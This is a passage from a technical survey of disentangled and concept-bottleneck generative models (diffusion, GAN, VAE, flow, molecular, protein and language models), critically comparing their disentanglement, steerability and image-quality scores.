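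InfoDiffusion can also draw its codes directly from the prior. In that case, an ordinary diffusion model that doesn't receive the code runs the first half of the denoising steps. Wang and colleagues found that this gave better images than using InfoDiffusion for every step. Coarse structure appears early in denoising, so the ordinary model may determine much of the pose and face shape. The FID of 23.6 that later papers quote for InfoDiffusion comes from this procedure.

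Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, instead started from a finished diffusion model and left it unchanged, much as DisCo does with a GAN. They trained an encoder that produces a separate code $z^i$ for each factor, and a second network that turns each code into a correction to the denoising direction. The method rests on the formula

$$\nabla\log p(x_t|z^1,\dots,z^N)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log p(z^i|x_t),$$

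where the gradients are with respect to the noisy image $x_t$. The frozen model supplies the first term on the right, and the new network estimates the others. Adding the corrections assumes that the codes are independent once the noisy image is known. This is only approximate early in denoising, when noise hides almost everything and age still predicts hair colour.

Besides a reconstruction loss, training includes a disentangling loss, which works as follows.

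1. Choose one of the codes at random.
2. Predict the clean image twice, once with the frozen model alone and once with the correction from the chosen code.
3. Encode both predictions.
4. Penalise the correction network if the other codes changed, or if the chosen code did not move towards its value for the original photograph.

Without this loss, DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D fell from 0.723 to 0.414. When Yang and colleagues let the loss change the encoder as well as the correction network, DCI fell to 0.026. They suspect the loss interfered with the encoder and prevented reconstruction. As with ID-GAN, it was important to protect the encoder from one of the training objectives.

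### One VAE trained at many penalties, followed by diffusion

The multi-beta VAE of Uppal and colleagues connects a heavily regularised code to a detailed one. A single encoder and decoder handle a whole range of penalties, with β as an extra input. At each training step, the program draws β between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z_\beta|x)}[\log p(x|z_\beta)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\beta|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

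At β = 0 this is a plain autoencoder, at β = 0.5 it is an ordinary VAE, and at β = 1 only the penalty remains. Dividing by $1-\beta$ gives the penalty a relative weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so β = 0.8 here corresponds to β = 4 in a standard beta-VAE.

The second stage freezes the VAE and trains a diffusion model to move from codes with high β to codes with low β. A code at level β is

$$z_\beta=f(x,\beta)+\sigma_\beta\epsilon,$$

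where $f$ is the encoder's mean, $\sigma_\beta$ the learned noise level and $\epsilon$ standard Gaussian noise. An ordinary diffusion model only has to remove noise, but here the mean also changes with β. The network therefore makes two predictions, $\hat\epsilon$ for the noise and $\hat\Delta$ for the change in the mean over a small step $\tau$. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{w(\beta)}\big\|\hat\epsilon(z_\beta,\beta)-\epsilon\big\|^2+\big\|f(x,\beta-\tau)-f(x,\beta)-\hat\Delta(z_\beta,\beta)\big\|^2\Big],$$

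where $w(\beta)$ sets the weight of each noise level. To generate a face, the program starts from pure noise at β = 1. At each step it removes the predicted noise, adjusts the mean and adds a smaller amount of noise. At β = 0 it decodes the result. To edit a photograph, a user encodes it at a high β, changes the code and runs the same process from there.

On Shapes3D, the model's MIG was 0.422, close to 0.411 for FactorVAE and 0.406 for the beta-TCVAE. Uppal and colleagues picked the best-scoring of 500 values of β for each data set. This selection requires labels and favours their model. The chosen β was 0.57 on Cars3D, 0.42 on Shapes3D and 0.56 on MPI3D. These values correspond to standard weights of about 1.3, 0.7 and 1.3, but the conversion is rough because the model also learns its decoder noise. The best codes therefore seem to have come from penalties close to an ordinary VAE's.

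No single β was best for every factor. On Cars3D, raising β increased the information that the best variable carried about camera pitch but reduced the information about the car's identity.

The source of the disentanglement is also unclear. In a standard VAE, it depends partly on each latent variable having its own noise level, but the multi-beta encoder gives every variable the same level. Rotating the code would therefore leave the objective unchanged, so any separation must come from the network architecture, the course of training or chance. To edit faces, Uppal and colleagues used directions found by principal component analysis, not individual variables.

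### One token per factor in a flow model

Chi and colleagues used flow matching instead of diffusion. A frozen, pretrained encoder compresses each photograph into a grid $z_1$. A second encoder, which they do train, describes the photograph with 20 numbers, and separate small networks expand each number into a token, a vector of 16 numbers. The flow network receives the tokens $S$ through cross-attention, which lets each position in the grid draw on different tokens. Its main loss is

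$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(z_t,S,t)-(z_1-z_0)\big\|^2,\qquad z_t=(1-t)z_0+tz_1,$$

where $z_0$ is Gaussian noise and $v$ the predicted velocity.

This loss depends only on the total velocity, so several tokens could carry hair colour without increasing it. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the velocity among the tokens. At each position in the grid, token $i$ receives a share $A_i$, and the shares add up to 1. Its component is $v_i=A_iv$. With $N$ tokens, the penalty on overlapping components is

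$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\left(\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}\right)^2,$$

and the full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$.

Suppose two tokens share the velocity at two positions, where it is equally large. If each token receives half of the velocity at both positions, their components are identical and the penalty is 1. If the first token receives 90 per cent at one position and 10 per cent at the other, and the second token receives the rest, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero only when no two tokens share a position with nonzero velocity.

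The penalty thus separates tokens by where they act in the image. This suits attributes that occupy different areas, such as the colours of a wall and a floor, but is less suited to an object's colour and shape, which occupy the same area. Even so, adding the penalty raised DCI disentanglement from 0.946 to 0.977 on Shapes3D and from 0.637 to 0.710 on MPI3D. Cross-attention had a larger effect. When Chi and colleagues replaced it with a mechanism that applies the code to all positions alike, DCI disentanglement fell to 0.684 on Shapes3D and 0.440 on MPI3D.

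The penalty weight was chosen by trying several values and keeping the largest that made the tokens more distinct without worsening the flow-matching loss or the images. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it excludes the settings that would reveal a trade-off. Reporting FID for each weight would have shown how disentangled the tokens could become before image quality began to fall.

### Eight models on CelebA

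The table also includes two other diffusion models. EncDiff (2024) feeds tokens to the generator through cross-attention, and DyGA (2025) separates codes with adjustable Gaussian anchors.

| Model | Year | Image generator | TAD (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 2016 | VAE decoder | 0.088 | 99.8 |
| DiffAE | 2022 | Diffusion | 0.155 | 22.7 |
| InfoDiffusion | 2023 | Diffusion | 0.299 | 23.6 |
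| DisDiff | 2023 | Frozen diffusion model | 0.305 | 18.2 |
| Multi-beta VAE | 2025 | Diffusion between codes | 0.378 | 17.9 |
| EncDiff | 2024 | Diffusion | 0.638 | 14.8 |
| DyGA | 2025 | Diffusion | 0.905 | 12.1 |
| Chi and colleagues' model | 2026 | Flow matching | 0.913 | 7.8 |

Both scores improve together almost all the way down the table. This would be surprising if disentanglement always made images much worse. It could still make them moderately worse, because differences in the models' generators, encoders and training methods could hide the effect. If a new generator lowered FID by 10 and the disentangling method raised it by 2, the table would show only an improvement of 8. ID-GAN is a real example, with a far lower FID than the beta-VAE but a slightly higher one than the plain GAN.

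EncDiff and Chi and colleagues' model are the most similar models in the later rows because both use the same factor encoder design. But Chi and colleagues replaced diffusion with flow matching and added the overlap penalty, so the change of generator could explain all of the drop in FID from 14.8 to 7.8.

Measuring FID with the disentangling term switched off would separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues removed their disentangling loss but reported only disentanglement scores on Shapes3D. Chi and colleagues removed the overlap penalty but also reported only disentanglement scores, on rendered images. Uppal and colleagues compare codes at many values of β but do not report FID for the same networks trained as an ordinary latent diffusion model. Only the DiffAE and InfoDiffusion rows come close to a matched comparison.

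Some differences between the rows are also less meaningful than they look. The FIDs of DisDiff and the multi-beta VAE differ by 0.3, but each has a measurement error of about 2. TAD sums the gaps for all detected attributes, and DiffAE had two such attributes while InfoDiffusion had three. TAD therefore nearly doubled from DiffAE to InfoDiffusion, although the average gap per attribute rose only from 0.08 to 0.10. The papers behind the later rows don't report how many attributes their scores include.

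The source of the codes may also affect the FID. Chi and colleagues' model gets its tokens by encoding an existing photograph, and they do not define a prior for drawing new ones. If the images used to calculate the FID were generated from such tokens, each image started with 20 numbers describing a real face. The set would then have roughly the right mixture of ages, poses and hair colours, and the FID would partly measure reconstruction.

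### Comparison with generators built only for quality

Uppal and colleagues also trained their model on images of 256 by 256 pixels and compared it with generators that had no disentanglement objective.

| Data | Multi-beta VAE | Best competitor in the comparison | Another competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.45 | ProjectedGAN, 3.08 | StyleGAN, 4.16 |
| LSUN Bedrooms | 3.2 | ADM, a diffusion model, 1.90 | StyleGAN, 2.35 |
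| CelebA-HQ | 6.41 | UDM, a diffusion model, 7.16 | LSGM, a latent diffusion model, 7.22 |

The multi-beta VAE had the lowest FID on CelebA-HQ, but its FID was 77 per cent higher than ProjectedGAN's on FFHQ and 68 per cent higher than ADM's on LSUN Bedrooms. Both competitors date from 2021. Uppal and colleagues describe the results as "comparable to state-of-the-art", which is generous for FFHQ and LSUN Bedrooms.

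FID may exaggerate the gap on FFHQ, because ProjectedGAN's discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. The multi-beta VAE had higher precision (0.72 against 0.65) and slightly higher recall (0.48 against 0.46). On LSUN Bedrooms, ADM scored better on all three measures, though only slightly on precision.

These gaps do not measure how much disentanglement reduces image quality either, since the networks have little in common. A better baseline would be the latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues. Uppal and colleagues built on its software but did not include the model in their comparison.

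The large models also use a different kind of code, a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position (4,096 in total), while the models scored on Shapes3D have 32 latent variables. Uppal and colleagues report no disentanglement scores for the large models, so their evidence that a single design gives both good images and a disentangled code of photographs comes mainly from the small CelebA images.

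### How much of the image the code determines

An experimenter can see what the code controls by holding it fixed and varying the noise. When Lee and colleagues did this with ID-GAN, the head angle, skin colour and overall hair structure stayed much the same, while expression, skin texture and identity changed. In InfoDiffusion, the noise changed details such as the background and hair style. One variable in InfoDiffusion's code controlled smiling, but expression in ID-GAN depended largely on the noise, so a user of ID-GAN would have no interpretable control for it.

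TAD and FID cannot detect this difference, and a generator that ignored the code completely could have an excellent score on both.

A simple calculation could fill the gap. Let $a$ be a classifier's score for an attribute such as smiling, measured on generated images. The share of its variance that the code determines is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(a\,|\,c)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

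If smiling scores have a variance of 1 across all images and an average variance of 0.7 among images that share a code, the code determines 30 per cent of the variation and the noise determines the rest. A percentage near zero would mean that the code gives almost no control over smiling, however well the encoder detects smiles in photographs.

Editing a real photograph requires control over the details as well. InfoDiffusion can recover them by running its denoising process in reverse, which turns the photograph into a noise image of the same size. A faithful edit then uses both the short interpretable code and this much larger noise image, which is not interpretable.

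The multi-beta VAE has no separate noise image to preserve the details of a photograph. When a user edits a photograph at a high β, the diffusion model has to fill in the details missing from the code, so an edited portrait may have the right hair colour and look like a real photograph but show a different person. Uppal and colleagues found that the results stayed sharp even at β = 0.9, but that smaller values of β gave images closer to the original.

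## Concept bottlenecks inside generative models

With most disentangled codes, someone has to inspect the trained model to learn what each latent variable controls. A concept bottleneck avoids this by assigning a named concept, such as smiling, to each part of a layer in advance, using labelled examples. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. Their network might predict a bird's wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then predict the species from those concepts alone. A generator needs more information, because no practical list of concepts describes everything in a portrait. Most generative versions therefore add a channel for unnamed content, and the main dispute about their image quality concerns that channel.

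### A layer with two embeddings for each concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) insert a concept bottleneck layer into a GAN, a VAE or a diffusion model and train the whole network together. The part of the generator before the layer computes a vector $h$, which the layer takes as input.

1. For each concept $i$, a small network turns $h$ into two embeddings, which are vectors of $m$ numbers. One, $w_i^+$, represents the concept as present, and the other, $w_i^-$, represents it as absent.
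2. Another network reads both embeddings and outputs $\hat c_i$, the predicted probability that the concept is present.
3. The layer mixes the embeddings in proportion to that probability:

$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^{+}+(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^{-}.$$

4. The layer joins the mixtures for all $k$ concepts and appends one more embedding, $w_{k+1}$, for everything the named concepts leave out. The rest of the generator turns these $m(k+1)$ numbers into an image.

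To add a smile, a user sets the predicted probability of smiling to 1. If the probability was 0.1, the smiling embedding changes from a mixture dominated by $w_i^-$ to $w_i^+$ alone, and the rest of the layer stays the same.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}.$$

The task loss is the generator's ordinary loss. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the labels. For each image, the orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine similarity between the named embeddings and the unnamed one:

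$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|w_i\cdot w_{k+1}|}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_{k+1}\rVert}.$$

The training objective discourages the unnamed embedding from pointing in the same direction as a named one. It does not require the named concepts to be independent of each other, so the model avoids the loss of generation quality that comes from sampling correlated factors independently. The method needs labels, but labelling about a fifth of the training images was enough to match the steerability of a model trained on a fully labelled set.

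On CelebA with eight concepts, attempts to add a concept with the GAN version succeeded 25.6 per cent of the time on average, as measured by a classifier. The rate was 9.2 per cent for ACGAN, a GAN that receives the concepts as inputs. With all 40 concepts, the rates were 23.1 per cent for the GAN version and 1.2 per cent for ACGAN. Success varied widely between concepts. The GAN version added "male" in 53.7 per cent of attempts but "mouth open" in only 8.2 per cent, below ACGAN's 13.5 per cent.

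The diffusion version was harder to steer, scoring 13.8 per cent on the eight concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that an inserted layer suits single-step models such as GANs better than diffusion models, and instead builds the concepts into the latent space where the diffusion runs. The layer's position may also matter. Ismail and colleagues place it after the middle block of the denoising network, but networks of this type usually have connections that carry image detail around that block. This detail never passes through the layer, so it may counteract edits made there.

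### Bottlenecks and controllers for a finished generator

To avoid training a generator from scratch, Kulkarni and colleagues insert a concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) between the two halves of a frozen generator. In StyleGAN2, the CB-AE's encoder converts a point $v$ in $\mathcal W$ into concept scores and an unnamed embedding. Its decoder converts these into a new point $v'$, from which StyleGAN2 generates the image.

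Training uses only generated images, which a separate classifier labels. The encoder learns to predict those labels, and the decoder learns to make $v'$ and its image match the originals. Further loss terms train the edits. The program changes a concept, generates a new image and penalises the autoencoder if the classifier does not detect the requested concept in it.

Kulkarni and colleagues also propose a concept controller, which has no decoder. It is a network $\Omega$ that predicts the concepts from $v$. To edit an image, the program searches for a small change to $v$ that makes the controller predict the desired concepts $c^*$:

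$$v^*=v+\delta,\qquad \delta=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_c\big(\Omega(v+\delta),\,c^*\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_c$ is the concept loss, and $\epsilon$ limits how much each number in $v$ can change. The controller has no effect on the image until someone requests an edit.

This protects image quality, but generation no longer passes through named concepts. Ismail and colleagues object to explaining generators with such add-on predictors, because a network can accurately predict a feature from a generator's internal values even if the output does not depend on that feature. The human check described earlier partly addresses this objection. People saw a smile in most of the images that the controller had edited to add one, so the changes it finds do affect smiling. However, this result does not show that the generator relies on the same concepts when it generates an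 unedited face.

### Image quality against each method's base model

Each row of the table compares a generator with the same kind of generator without the concept method.

| Method | Generator | Data | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer trained with the generator | StyleGAN2 | CelebA, 64 by 64 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Layer trained with the generator | StyleGAN2 | CUB birds, 128 by 128 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
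| Layer trained with the generator | Diffusion | CelebA, 64 by 64 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Layer trained with the generator | VAE | CelebA, 64 by 64 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| CB-AE | StyleGAN2 | CelebA-HQ | 7.66 | 9.52 |
| Concept controller | StyleGAN2 | CelebA-HQ | 7.66 | 7.65 |

The first four rows come from Ismail and colleagues, who kept the architecture, resolution and data processing fixed. The differences in these rows are all 0.3 or less, and one favours the concept layer. Taken at face value, these comparisons are among the best matched in the literature and show almost no penalty.

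There are two reasons for caution. An FID of 8.4 would put a plain VAE ahead of StyleGAN2 on the same photographs, but VAEs scored far worse than GANs in the *IB-GAN* comparison, so either the VAE or the measurement must have been unusual. More seriously, Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results, and their own comparison repeats the published figures.

The CB-AE raised FID by 24 per cent. StyleGAN2's weights did not change, so the increase comes from replacing $v$ with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it. The controller does not change unedited images, so its FID difference of 0.01 is noise.

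In another experiment with the CB-AE, better control came with worse image quality. The concept labels came from CLIP, which can label images by comparing them with short descriptions. Training with the full objective instead of a reduced one raised steerability from 6.5 to 20.6 per cent but worsened FID from 9.88 to 12.82. With labels from a classifier trained on labelled photographs, however, the full objective gave the best FID of the versions tested, 9.52. The worse FID in the CLIP experiment may therefore come from inaccurate labels. If CLIP often labels high cheekbones incorrectly, training the edits to match its labels could make the decoder produce odd images.

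### What the unnamed channel carries

Critics argue that the unnamed channel keeps image quality high by carrying nearly all the information, which would leave the named concepts with little influence on the image. An ablation supports the first part of this argument, since FID rose to 44.1 when Ismail and colleagues removed the unnamed embedding from their GAN version. Comparing FID with and without the full layer is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can generate images from named concepts alone.

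Ismail and colleagues reply that a predefined list can't cover every aspect of a face. Steerability also fell from 25.6 to 16.5 per cent without the channel, so the channel was not simply a way for the generator to ignore the concepts. This defence is reasonable if the goal is control, since someone who wants to add a smile doesn't need names for all the other features, but it is weaker if the goal is to explain the whole image. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the unnamed part of the CB-AE encoded sunglasses and earrings, which someone reading only the named concepts would miss.

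Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, study the same problem in classifiers. They find that an extra channel improves accuracy but makes predictions less interpretable, and they propose a way to measure and penalize a model's reliance on that channel. A similar measure for generators would make their FIDs easier to interpret. Another option is to make the remaining content readable. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) places named units beside features learned by a sparse autoencoder, which describes each image with a few active features from a large set, so a person can inspect them one at a time.

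The channel causes a different problem if it also carries information about the named concepts, which researchers call concept leakage. If the unnamed embedding records that a face is not smiling, setting the smile probability to 1 gives the generator contradictory instructions. The orthogonality loss seems to help, since steerability fell to 19.9 per cent without it. But perpendicular embeddings can still contain the same information. Suppose that $s$ measures how broadly a face smiles, and that the two embeddings are

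$$w_{\text{smile}}=(s,0),\qquad w_{\text{unnamed}}=(0,s).$$

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of zero for every face, yet each encodes the smile exactly. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge leakage as a limitation of their method.

Information can also leak in the other direction, from the rest of the image into a named part of the layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a unit can predict its concept well and still carry other information. In the layer of Ismail and colleagues, both embeddings for the smiling concept are computed from $h$ and can encode hair colour, so switching between them could change the hair. The paper proposes an extra loss that removes information unrelated to its concept from each unit.

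Even a single probability can carry information unrelated to its concept. For example, a generator could treat both 0.91 and 0.93 as a smile and use the difference to decide whether to draw glasses. Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) therefore pass only hard values, present or absent, to the generator in *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*. They report that this consistently improved steerability. Their model can also generate an image directly from a chosen set of concepts, whereas earlier designs could only edit concepts in an existing image.

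### A generator without the unnamed channel

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, remove both the unnamed channel and the decoder. They keep StyleGAN2 frozen and train an energy function for each of eight concepts. An energy function assigns lower values to more likely points in the latent space. Generation starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the point $v$ in the direction that lowers the weighted sum of the energies:

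$$v_{t-1}=v_t-\eta\,\nabla_{v_t}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\omega_k\,e(v_t,c_k,t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weight $\omega_k$ is 1 for a concept the user wants and −0.001 for one the user wants to exclude. StyleGAN2 then turns the final point into a face.

On 5,000 generated faces, CoCo-Bot's FID was 9.74 and the CB-AE's was 9.77. CoCo-Bot's images matched the intended concepts 75.7 per cent of the time, and the CB-AE's 74.4 per cent. A later *CoCo-Bot* poster by Kim, Jang and colleagues reports the same accuracies and the same FID for the CB-AE, but gives CoCo-Bot's FID as 6.47. Neither version reports the FID of the unmodified StyleGAN2 on the same number of images, so these figures cannot show whether the method reduces image quality. *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of the same work, which was later renamed CoBELa.

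Eight yes-or-no concepts have only 256 combinations, so Kim and colleagues' claim that all information passes through explicit concepts can't be literally true of the finished face. The remaining detail must now come from the starting noise and from the energy networks, which receive the whole point $v_t$. This change may still help with leakage, since fresh noise contains no record of whether an earlier face was smiling.

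### Molecules

Molecules allow a cleaner test of concept edits because software can check exactly whether a molecule contains a given structure. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, added a bottleneck to a VAE that generates molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms. Their concepts are substructures, such as a ring of four atoms. They trained models with 10 and 35 concepts, choosing concepts that were each present in about half of the molecules and, for some models, also uncorrelated with each other.

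The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) is the chemical counterpart of FID, and lower is better. Validity is the percentage of outputs that are chemically possible, and uniqueness is the percentage of valid outputs that differ from each other.

| Model | FCD | Valid (%) | Unique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 6.60 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| 10 concepts | 5.28 | 69.9 | 83.0 |
| 10 uncorrelated concepts | 4.99 | 74.1 | 83.6 |
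| 35 concepts | 4.49 | 70.3 | 91.6 |
| 35 uncorrelated concepts | 6.14 | 68.5 | 88.8 |

All four bottlenecks brought the set of generated molecules closer to the real data, but three produced fewer valid molecules. Balaji and colleagues report no variation between runs for these scores.

The named concepts probably do not fully explain the better FCD. In the models with 10 or 35 ordinary concepts, the predictions agreed with the generated molecules only 62 to 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. The decoder must also have used something other than yes-or-no answers, such as the exact values of the predictions. It adds no randomness, so ten yes-or-no answers could produce at most 1,024 different molecules, but the model with ten ordinary concepts produced about 5,800 different valid ones in 10,000 attempts.

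Edits were less reliable than the FCD might suggest. With ten ordinary concepts, the bottleneck model succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts to add a substructure, compared with 16 per cent for a VAE that received the concepts as inputs. But only 55 per cent of the other concepts stayed the same, compared with 78 per cent for the VAE. With 35 uncorrelated concepts, the bottleneck model succeeded slightly less often than the VAE (13.5 compared with 15.1 per cent). Balaji and colleagues suspect that leakage is the cause.

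Some failures may instead come from requests for chemically impossible molecules. Balaji and colleagues tested edits that changed several concepts at once to reach the nearest combination in the training data. For all four sets of concepts, the bottleneck added the target substructure more often than the baseline did. The controller did poorly on these edits. When it edited a single concept, allowing larger changes raised its success rate but disturbed more of the other concepts.

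### Language models

Language models provide the most direct test of leakage into an unnamed channel. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a layer of named neurons to Llama3-8B, with a group of unnamed neurons beside it. Both groups feed a single linear layer that predicts the next token. Each named neuron represents a concept taken from the labels of four text datasets, such as positive and negative reviews or four kinds of news.

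To remove concept information from the unnamed neurons, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from them, while training the neurons to make the classifier's predictions uniform. They also trained a version without this adversarial step. They measured steerability as the share of generated texts that a classifier assigned to the requested concept, and quality as the texts' perplexity under the original Llama3-8B, which is lower for more predictable text.

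| Text collection | Steerability, with removal | Steerability, without | Perplexity, with removal | Perplexity, without | Perplexity, no bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 0.82 | 0.57 | 116.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.95 | 0.69 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 0.85 | 0.52 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia articles | 0.76 | 0.21 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 41.5 |

Without the removal step, steerability fell on every collection, most sharply on DBpedia. This supports the critics' claim that a model can use unnamed neurons in place of the named ones, even when the named neurons predict their concepts accurately. It also shows that training can prevent much of the problem. Some leakage may remain, because a linear classifier cannot detect every way of encoding a concept.

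Removing the information raised perplexity by only 2 to 7 per cent on three of the collections, but almost doubled it on SST2. Compared with an ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B, the full method nearly doubled perplexity on Yelp and raised it by 46 per cent on AG News and 37 per cent on SST2, but lowered it by 9 per cent on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar and point out that text which is not fluent can reach about 500. This suggests that the output is still readable, but the figures do not show that the bottleneck leaves quality unaffected. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of quality, since dull, repetitive text can have low perplexity.

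Protein models use the same methods to generate amino acid sequences. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 718 concepts, including biological functions and chemical properties. They again used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted hidden amino acids in antibodies. At 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model scored 3.20, worse than the 2.62 and 2.74 of two models that were trained on the same data but received concept values as inputs. At 24 million parameters, the bottleneck model scored 4.29, between the other two models' scores of 4.57 and 4.07.

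The comparison favours the other models, because the bottleneck model had to predict the properties itself. A closer baseline would be the same network without concepts, trained on the same sequences. The bottleneck may have reduced generation quality, but it produced changes in the target property about three times as large as those from the other designs.

In the largest test so far, the company Guide Labs released an eight-billion-parameter language model in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. The later paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), puts the model within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in their data and design. The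 gap could come from the smaller training budget, the concept layer or both.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* presents the concept module as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. According to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, however, the module has 33,732 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones (101,196). These counts do not measure how much the model depends on the unnamed concepts. The path from the concepts to the output uses only addition and multiplication, so an experimenter can calculate each concept's contribution to a prediction and add up the share from the unnamed ones.

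## Latent structure that improves generation

Most current image generators work in two stages, like the latent diffusion models described earlier. An autoencoder, called the tokenizer, compresses the images, and a diffusion or flow model learns to generate the compressed codes. SD-VAE, the tokenizer from Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion work, reduces a 256-by-256-pixel image from 196,608 colour values to 4,096 numbers, so the second network needs much less computation. Diffusion models can also work directly on pixels. *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes one that reached an FID of 1.46 on ImageNet, though it also uses features from a frozen vision network.

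Tokenizers are usually VAEs in which the penalty that ties codes to the prior has almost no effect. According to *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders* (2026), developers often give this penalty a weight of about $10^{-6}$. A tokenizer therefore has almost none of the pressure that separates variables in a beta-VAE. Its code can still have other kinds of structure, some of which improve the generated images.

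### Better reconstruction, worse generation

In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) trained tokenizers that differed in how many numbers they stored at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. Tokenizers that stored more numbers reconstructed photographs better, but diffusion models trained on their codes generated worse images.

To reduce this conflict, Yao and colleagues tied the code to a pretrained vision network, usually DINOv2. Their tokenizer, VA-VAE, has two extra loss terms. Let $z_i$ be the code at position $i$, $f_i$ the frozen network's features for the same part of the image, and $f'_i$ those features after a linear map to the length of $z_i$. The terms are

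$$\frac1N\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-m_1-\cos(z_i,f'_i)\big)$$

and

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,\,|\cos(z_i,z_j)-\cos(f_i,f_j)|-m_2\big).$$

The first loss pulls each code vector towards the direction of the matching DINOv2 features. With $m_1=0.5$, it stops pulling once the cosine similarity reaches 0.5, which leaves the code some freedom to record detail. The second loss compares pairs of positions. If DINOv2 gives two patches of fur similar features, their codes should be similar too.

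| Numbers per position | Tied to DINOv2 | rFID | gFID, smaller generator | gFID, larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 16 | Yes | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | No | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 32 | Yes | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | No | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

The alignment made reconstruction slightly worse and generation better in every case, with the largest gains for the longer codes. The conflict remained, since codes with 64 numbers per position still gave much worse images than codes with 32. After longer training, the 32-number version reached an FID of 1.35 with guidance.

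The conflict depends partly on computing power. A longer code contains more detail for the diffusion model to learn, and a small model with a fixed training budget learns it badly. When Yao and colleagues enlarged the generator without using alignment, the gap in generation quality between codes of 16 and 32 numbers narrowed, but it was still noticeable at 1.6 billion parameters.

### Using a vision network as the encoder

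In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2 itself as the encoder. They froze it and trained only a decoder to turn its features back into images. Each image becomes a 16 by 16 grid with 768 numbers at each position, or 196,608 in total, as many as the image has colour values. The reconstructions had an rFID of 0.49, better than SD-VAE's 0.62, although DINOv2's training does not aim to preserve pixels.

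A standard diffusion model did poorly on these codes, with a gFID of 23.08 compared with 7.13 on SD-VAE's codes. Zheng and colleagues then lowered gFID to 4.81 by shifting the training towards higher noise levels to suit the much larger code. They also trained the decoder on slightly noisy codes, because a diffusion model's output is never perfectly clean. This lowered gFID to 4.28 but raised rFID from 0.49 to 0.57, so a small conflict between reconstruction and generation remained. With a wider output network and longer training, gFID fell to 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it.

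The same diffusion model trained on raw pixels, with 768 numbers at each position, had a gFID of 51.09 instead of 4.28. The good result therefore cannot be due to the size of the code, and is probably due to how DINOv2 arranges images in its feature space. Part of the advantage may also come from DINOv2's training data, which contained far more images than ImageNet.

Later work found that longer codes do not always make generation worse. In *RecTok* (2026), adding dimensions to the code consistently improved the generated images. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that averaging features from several of the encoder's last layers gave a better balance of reconstruction and generation than using the last layer alone.

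### Send-VAE and attributes that are easy to read

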